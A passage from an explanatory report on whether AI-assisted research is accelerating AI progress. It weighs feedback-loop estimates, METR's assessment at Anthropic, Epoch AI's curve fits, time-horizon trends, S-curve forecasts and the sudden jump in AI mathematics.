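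About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Supporters of large teams can cite this result, but Naam replies that the size of the team does not show what the additional agents contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the result with what 100 or 1,000 agents could do.

Naam's argument is strongest for research that depends on a single difficult idea. Much AI research is made up of many separate improvements, such as the 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. A laboratory can also use more efficient software to run a smarter model rather than more copies of the same one. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that more copies alone would produce an explosion, but weaker evidence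 against a loop in which each generation of researchers is also more capable.

### Busier laboratories

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between automating tasks and speeding up progress. This matters because much of the evidence from AI companies is about tasks. The changes below cover different periods and two companies, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Company | Change |
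|---|---|---|
| Tokens used per researcher | OpenAI | 124 times |
| Productivity, as staff estimate it | Anthropic | 12 times |
| Code added per person per day | Anthropic | 8 times |
| Yearly gain on a capability index | Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| Experiments per researcher | OpenAI | 1.6 times |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure also implies a large gain in research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all suggest that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output.

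Eight times as much code could produce a much smaller gain in research output. Suppose output depends on code and on other work, and each doubling of code alone raises output by 26 per cent. Eight times as much code is three doublings, so output doubles. But the assumption about quality is a weak point, because AI systems can write long programs very cheaply. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

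The staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to earlier research in which people had trouble judging how much AI helped them. One METR study from 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down.

Better evidence would compare how much AI agents and people spend to make actual improvements, as METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026, does. Suppose agents can make a training program 5 per cent faster for $1,000 but need $100,000 for the next 5 per cent, while people need $20,000 each time. The agents cost a twentieth as much as people for the first improvement but five times as much for the second. Someone who looked only at the first would greatly overestimate how much the agents could improve the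 program on their own.

Cunningham and colleagues say many people have noticed this kind of rapid decline when agents optimise algorithms by themselves. METR's modest early results on the NanoGPT speedrun fit the pattern.

Researchers disagree about whether to call a feedback loop with such large losses "recursive self-improvement". Some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others, including Nathan Lambert according to METR, reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Lambert, who writes about language models, prefers to call what is happening now "lossy self-improvement". That phrase fits the table above, in which very large increases in activity go with much smaller increases in progress.

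Such losses don't necessarily slow progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI are getting harder to find, but they also find that progress is accelerating even though each unit costs more. This supports the argument's first premise, that each step is harder than the last, but not its conclusion that progress slows, because laboratories have increased their effort faster than the difficulty has grown.

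### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

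METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes these passages from METR's report.

The most precise public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

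The result depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

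METR had access to figures for training compute in many areas, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Compute may still have grown throughout, but steady growth would have helped in both periods and so could not explain the difference between them.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80 per cent, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, 80 per cent of that increase means AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

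METR heard that most of the speed-up still came from AI systems assisting people rather than working autonomously, but saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

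The investigation's biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much.

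METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models. But researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and members of METR's team disagreed with each other. The central estimate is therefore an expert judgement based on unusually good access, and readers have to take more of it on trust than METR thought ideal.

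The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI may be improving faster than on other work. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR mentioned both possibilities, and added that its estimate could instead understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, chips or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

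### A faster pace or a self-sustaining loop

METR's result appears to conflict with the estimates of a loop too weak to sustain itself, but a weak loop can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain *s* times as large, which leads to another in turn. If *s* is below 1, the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

The table shows this total for several strengths.

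| Strength of the loop, *s* | Total progress from a gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If other inputs keep growing as before, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress and then stops raising it, so a doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself. If AI's help made Anthropic 1.8 times as fast and this is the full effect of the loop, the loop's strength is about 0.44. That is less than half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, and not far from Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56.

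METR's result is harder to reconcile with Naam's figure of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster in the long run. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up of 15 to 30 per cent for 2026, according to thezvi. The feedback loop at Anthropic is probably stronger than Naam estimated, unless METR is badly wrong about the index or AI's share.

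Sceptics can reasonably reply that coding agents became widely useful in a short time, and that this could temporarily double the pace even if the loop is weak. A laboratory can make the switch from writing most of its code by hand to delegating it only once. Progress would then slow again as researchers reached harder problems, as in the earlier example of a laboratory whose productivity doubles only once. A year of data is too short to distinguish such a burst from the start of a lasting acceleration.

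The strength of the loop can also change. Eth and Davidson's *r* describes research done entirely by AI, whereas people still direct the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so *r* could be above 1 even if the loop is too weak today. As AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, each improvement in AI could raise research effort by more than the last one did. Naam objects that even fully automated research would face diminishing returns, and whether it could overcome them depends on how well extra agents and better models can replace human judgement and scarce chips.

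Anthropic similarly distinguished present from future effects. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that can be met by either an observed or an expected speed-up. After reading the investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on the observed effects of current ones.

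METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but this doesn't show how much of the new pace Anthropic could keep without more chips. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Leading laboratories are still adding both, so none has yet tested whether its own loop can do this.

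## Whether measured gains have slowed, levelled off or compounded

If harder steps were already slowing AI down, yearly gains would be shrinking on some broad measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) checked four measures for a change of pace: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon at 50 per cent success, a measure Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

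Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|
| One straight line | stays the same |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for all others | is constant within each group, but can differ between them |
| A line with at most one break | may change once |
| A line with a logarithmic term | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | rises by the same amount every year |
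| Power law | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | becomes infinite on a definite date |

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon in hours, so even a straight line means the hours double at regular intervals.

A flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a straight line, even when it is only following noise. Epoch AI therefore scored the curves on results it had left out of the fitting. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and testing new predictions after each addition, until the data ran out. It also checked whether dropping a few results would change the ranking of the curves.

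ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the results don't establish exactly how fast progress has become.

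The two straight lines show the yearly gain in ECI rising once, when reasoning models arrived, and then staying at its new level. A self-sustaining feedback loop would keep raising the yearly gain. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that it was still speeding up.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line, with no change of pace, predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

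The choice of curves also limits the study. Only the two with separate or broken lines could bend downwards, and none was S-shaped, so the study mainly compared acceleration with steady progress. Still, if gains had begun to shrink before April 2026, the accelerating curves' predictions should have been too high, and the single straight line should have predicted more accurately.

Later figures show no slowdown either. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If each doubling of the time horizon adds about 5 points, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's.

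### How fast time horizons have grown

METR's direct measurements give similar figures. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update. At these three rates, the horizon grows by factors of about 3.3, 7 and 10 a year.

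*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of some well-known models. The last column shows the average time per doubling since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
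| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR estimates a horizon by finding tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Each doubling since GPT-5 took about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, which is longer than in the original trend, but less than a month and a half if it was 66 hours.

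METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger task suite in January, acknowledged that few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

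Small statistical choices also matter more near the top of the suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed earlier ones less. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent cut equals little more than one month of progress. The correction hardly affects the long-term trend, but it could easily create or hide a change of pace between two releases.

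Horizons at 80 per cent success are shorter, so METR can still measure them when the 50 per cent horizon is beyond its longest tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used the 80 per cent horizon to test for an acceleration. He estimated from Anthropic's version of ECI that Mythos Preview should reach about 6 hours at 80 per cent success and about 40 hours at 50 per cent, which is beyond METR's longest task, which took 30.

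It reached about 4 hours, according to the METR chart reproduced in Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. That was less than Todd expected, but Opus 4.6 had managed about 1 hour two months earlier. Todd thought the most likely reason for such a jump was chance or an unusually large training run. METR later investigated at Anthropic and attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI's help with research.

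In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks instead of timing people doing them. If the estimates for the longest tasks are double the true times, one of the recent doublings didn't happen.

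The same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time humans take adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

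This makes the recent speed-up look larger. Doublings took longest between GPT-4 and o1, when models crossed most of the easy part of the scale. They have come faster since then, even though models have been on the harder part.

### The reported wall of 2024

The faster trend began just as many people thought progress was stalling. In late 2024 Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Among the reactions TIME collected, the AI critic Gary Marcus said that the field seemed to have "hit a wall", and Sam Altman replied that there was no wall. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the gains from bigger models had levelled off.

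Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave reasons not to draw strong conclusions from a year with little apparent progress. GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase would take up to a million chips, more than any company had in one cluster. Expectations were also extremely high. Sevilla had the impression that some people at the leading companies had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then.

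The reports were partly right, because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between 2023 and 2025. But Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in capability to early 2024, several months before the reports appeared. In the 14 months after OpenAI released o1, the longest measured time horizon grew 18-fold, from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

Marcus and Sutskever had evidence about one way of improving models, and developers found another. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made this distinction at the time, telling TIME that every tenfold increase in scale requires different innovations and that this doesn't have to slow AI progress overall.

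### An S-curve fitted to the time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, made a more formal case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the yearly gain stops rising and starts to fall, was 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any such point lay far in the future.

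This type of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the horizon could at most double from its level in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. The curve passed close to that value, so its ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours.

The S-curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential when Ge and colleagues measured the error in minutes, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 10 per cent error counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. In minutes, errors on the early models hardly matter, because their horizons were so short. Ge and colleagues also tested their curves on the data they had fitted them to, which Epoch AI's method avoids.

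To explain why progress might look exponential and then stop, they split capability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *b* is the capability of the base model, and *r* is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ (gamma) set how much each part contributes. *b* and *r* each follow their own S-curve over time.

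Suppose base models have levelled off at a horizon of 30 minutes, and reasoning can multiply that by up to 20. When reasoning is 5 per cent of the way to its ceiling, the horizon is about one hour. At 50 per cent it is more than 5 hours, and at 95 per cent it is 9.5 hours. The horizon keeps growing after base models have stopped improving, but it can never pass 10 hours.

In the fitted model, the inflection point was November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues therefore expected a plateau soon unless there was another breakthrough as important as reasoning. They said they aimed to offer a plausible alternative to exponential growth, and that the data alone could not rule out either.

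They also proved that multiplying several S-curves together gives nearly exponential growth, followed by a plateau once the last of them flattens. If three technologies have inflection points at years 4, 8 and 12, the formula has capability growing about 81,000-fold in the first four years, 2,900-fold in the next four, 56-fold in the four after that, and twofold in the final four.

The growth rate in this simplified product can only fall, because each technology contributes less as it matures. The growth rate METR measured rose after 2023. The product could reproduce that rise only if a new technology began contributing partway through, as reasoning does in the fitted model. The plateau therefore depends on the assumption that no further technology will arrive, and fitting an S-curve to old results cannot test that assumption.

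### What happened after the forecast

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve), Scott Alexander reports that the next model released after the analysis was well above the predicted curve. He compares the forecast with a long series of solar power forecasts, which kept predicting that growth was about to level off, and with United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. In each case, the forecasters assumed that the trend would bend at about the time they made their forecasts.

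On METR's larger task suite, GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 3 hours, so the equivalent ceiling for the single S-curve would be a little over 6 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. The confidence interval for that estimate started at 5 hours, so this result alone did not refute the forecast, but horizons of about a working week by November did.

Until about July 2026, the two-part model and METR's old exponential gave similar forecasts, so at first the model's error did not come from flattening too early. If GPT-5's 3-hour time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 9 hours in July 2026, a level Opus 4.6 had probably passed in February. Forecasters who expected fast progress were surprised too. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that forecasts about software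 engineering made on 14 January already felt much too conservative.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

An S-curve looks nearly exponential at first, as the spring with a limited length did. The table compares three horizons that start at 1 hour and initially double every four months.

| After | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
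| 2 years | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |
| 4 years | 4,096 hours | 804 hours | 98 hours |

After one year, the horizon with the lowest ceiling is only 7 per cent below the one with no ceiling. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 covered a 13-fold range, and measurements that uncertain could not distinguish the three horizons even after two years. One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves to its data is that tiny changes in the early results lead to very different ceilings.

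The same uncertainty means that an exponential fit is not evidence against a ceiling. Alexander agrees that every exponential trend must end. The world airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each reaching its limit before a better one replaced it, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Engineers could have calculated the last engine's limit, and economists could have seen that no country wanted to pay for the next one.

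Someone who expects AI to level off can use the same kind of evidence, such as limits on chips, electricity or money. For people with no such model, Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the trend from 2019, which gives it another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two.

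The rule is weak evidence, because its answer depends on which trend it is applied to. The faster progress that began in 2024 was only about two years old when Alexander wrote, so under the rule it had a 50 per cent chance of ending within another two years. A return to the slower pace of 2019 to 2023 would count as a slowdown, even though AI would still be improving quickly.

### Slower gains in real work

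Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside the companies that build it. According to Naam, models complete real tasks with 80 per cent success up to a length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on ECI and METR's tasks are much longer, at about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6 hours for Google (41 times). The length of real tasks that models could complete at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

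Part of the gap exists because METR used outside engineers, who took roughly ten times as long as its own staff on some tasks. Adjusting for this would still leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

Real work is also messier than a test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a program can score every test task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

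OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging than Naam's 80 per cent horizon. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose a great deal between March and October:

| Human time needed for the task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, these figures imply that the 50 per cent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to more than 2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This rough calculation extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table, but its result for October matches Naam's figure.

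The two horizons can diverge in this way if agents fail at some kinds of work however long the task is. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. An agent that can't do 15 per cent of all requests must succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, and one that can't do 20 per cent must succeed at all the rest.

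The slow growth of the 80 per cent horizon shows that agents are still unreliable, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised. It is weaker evidence that their abilities are growing slowly. As iXBT notes, researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Both sets of figures come from the companies' own work, and the OpenAI series covers less than a year.

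Models have improved more slowly at tasks that require judgement than at tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), none was good enough for METR to use, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

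OpenAI's researchers see a similar weakness in their own agents, according to iXBT. They think people are still better at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had worked out ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher doubted that people would remain better at choosing ideas for long.

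OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. It is harder to say how quickly models are improving at judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work with hard-to-check results to remain difficult to establish.

Sales are another measure of real use. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers evidently find the systems more useful, but much of this acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates.

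OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

### The jump in mathematics

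In a few years, AI models went from solving school mathematics problems to helping to solve major open ones. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on FrontierMath in August 2025. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, and said that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

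Steady improvement can produce a jump like this when success requires passing a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, and a model solves each one as soon as its ability reaches the problem's difficulty. The difficulties follow a bell curve centred on level 10, with about two-thirds of them within half a level of it. If ability rises by one level a year, the model has solved 0 problems at level 8, 23 at level 9, 500 at level 10 and 977 at level 11. It therefore solves almost all of the problems in the two years after it reaches level 9, following years in which it solved almost none.

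Open problems are especially likely to bunch together in this way, because people have already tried and failed to solve them. A model can get much better at problems with known answers without solving any open ones. Once it passes the best mathematicians on some type of problem, many open problems of that type come within reach, and its developer can run copies on thousands of them at once.

The broad indices fit this explanation. OpenAI's version of ECI rose only slightly faster in the year of the major proofs than the rate Epoch AI estimated for the earlier reasoning models. If a jump in general ability had caused the jump in mathematical results, the index should have jumped too. Some real acceleration may still have contributed, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, and a sudden gain in one subject could barely change an average over many benchmarks.

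The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of the speed of progress in mathematics.

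A threshold would make such a change hard to predict. If an employer accepted only work that fully met its standard, a model that improved from 30 to 80 per cent of that standard would pass no more tasks than before. A further gain of the same size might let it pass most of them. For the same reason, the models' failure to produce useful evaluations in METR's test is weak evidence that they will take long to do so, especially as the best model is already close to the threshold.

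But AI research differs from mathematics in ways that could prevent an equally sharp jump. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts and discard the failures. Testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips, and nobody can automatically check whether a research direction was worth choosing. The parts of AI research most likely to see a similar jump soon are those with quick tests that need little computing power, such as making code run faster or improving small training runs. Even on one such task, the NanoGPT speedrun, METR's early results were modest, so a sharp improvement by AI agents on that contest would be one of the first signs that Patel is right.
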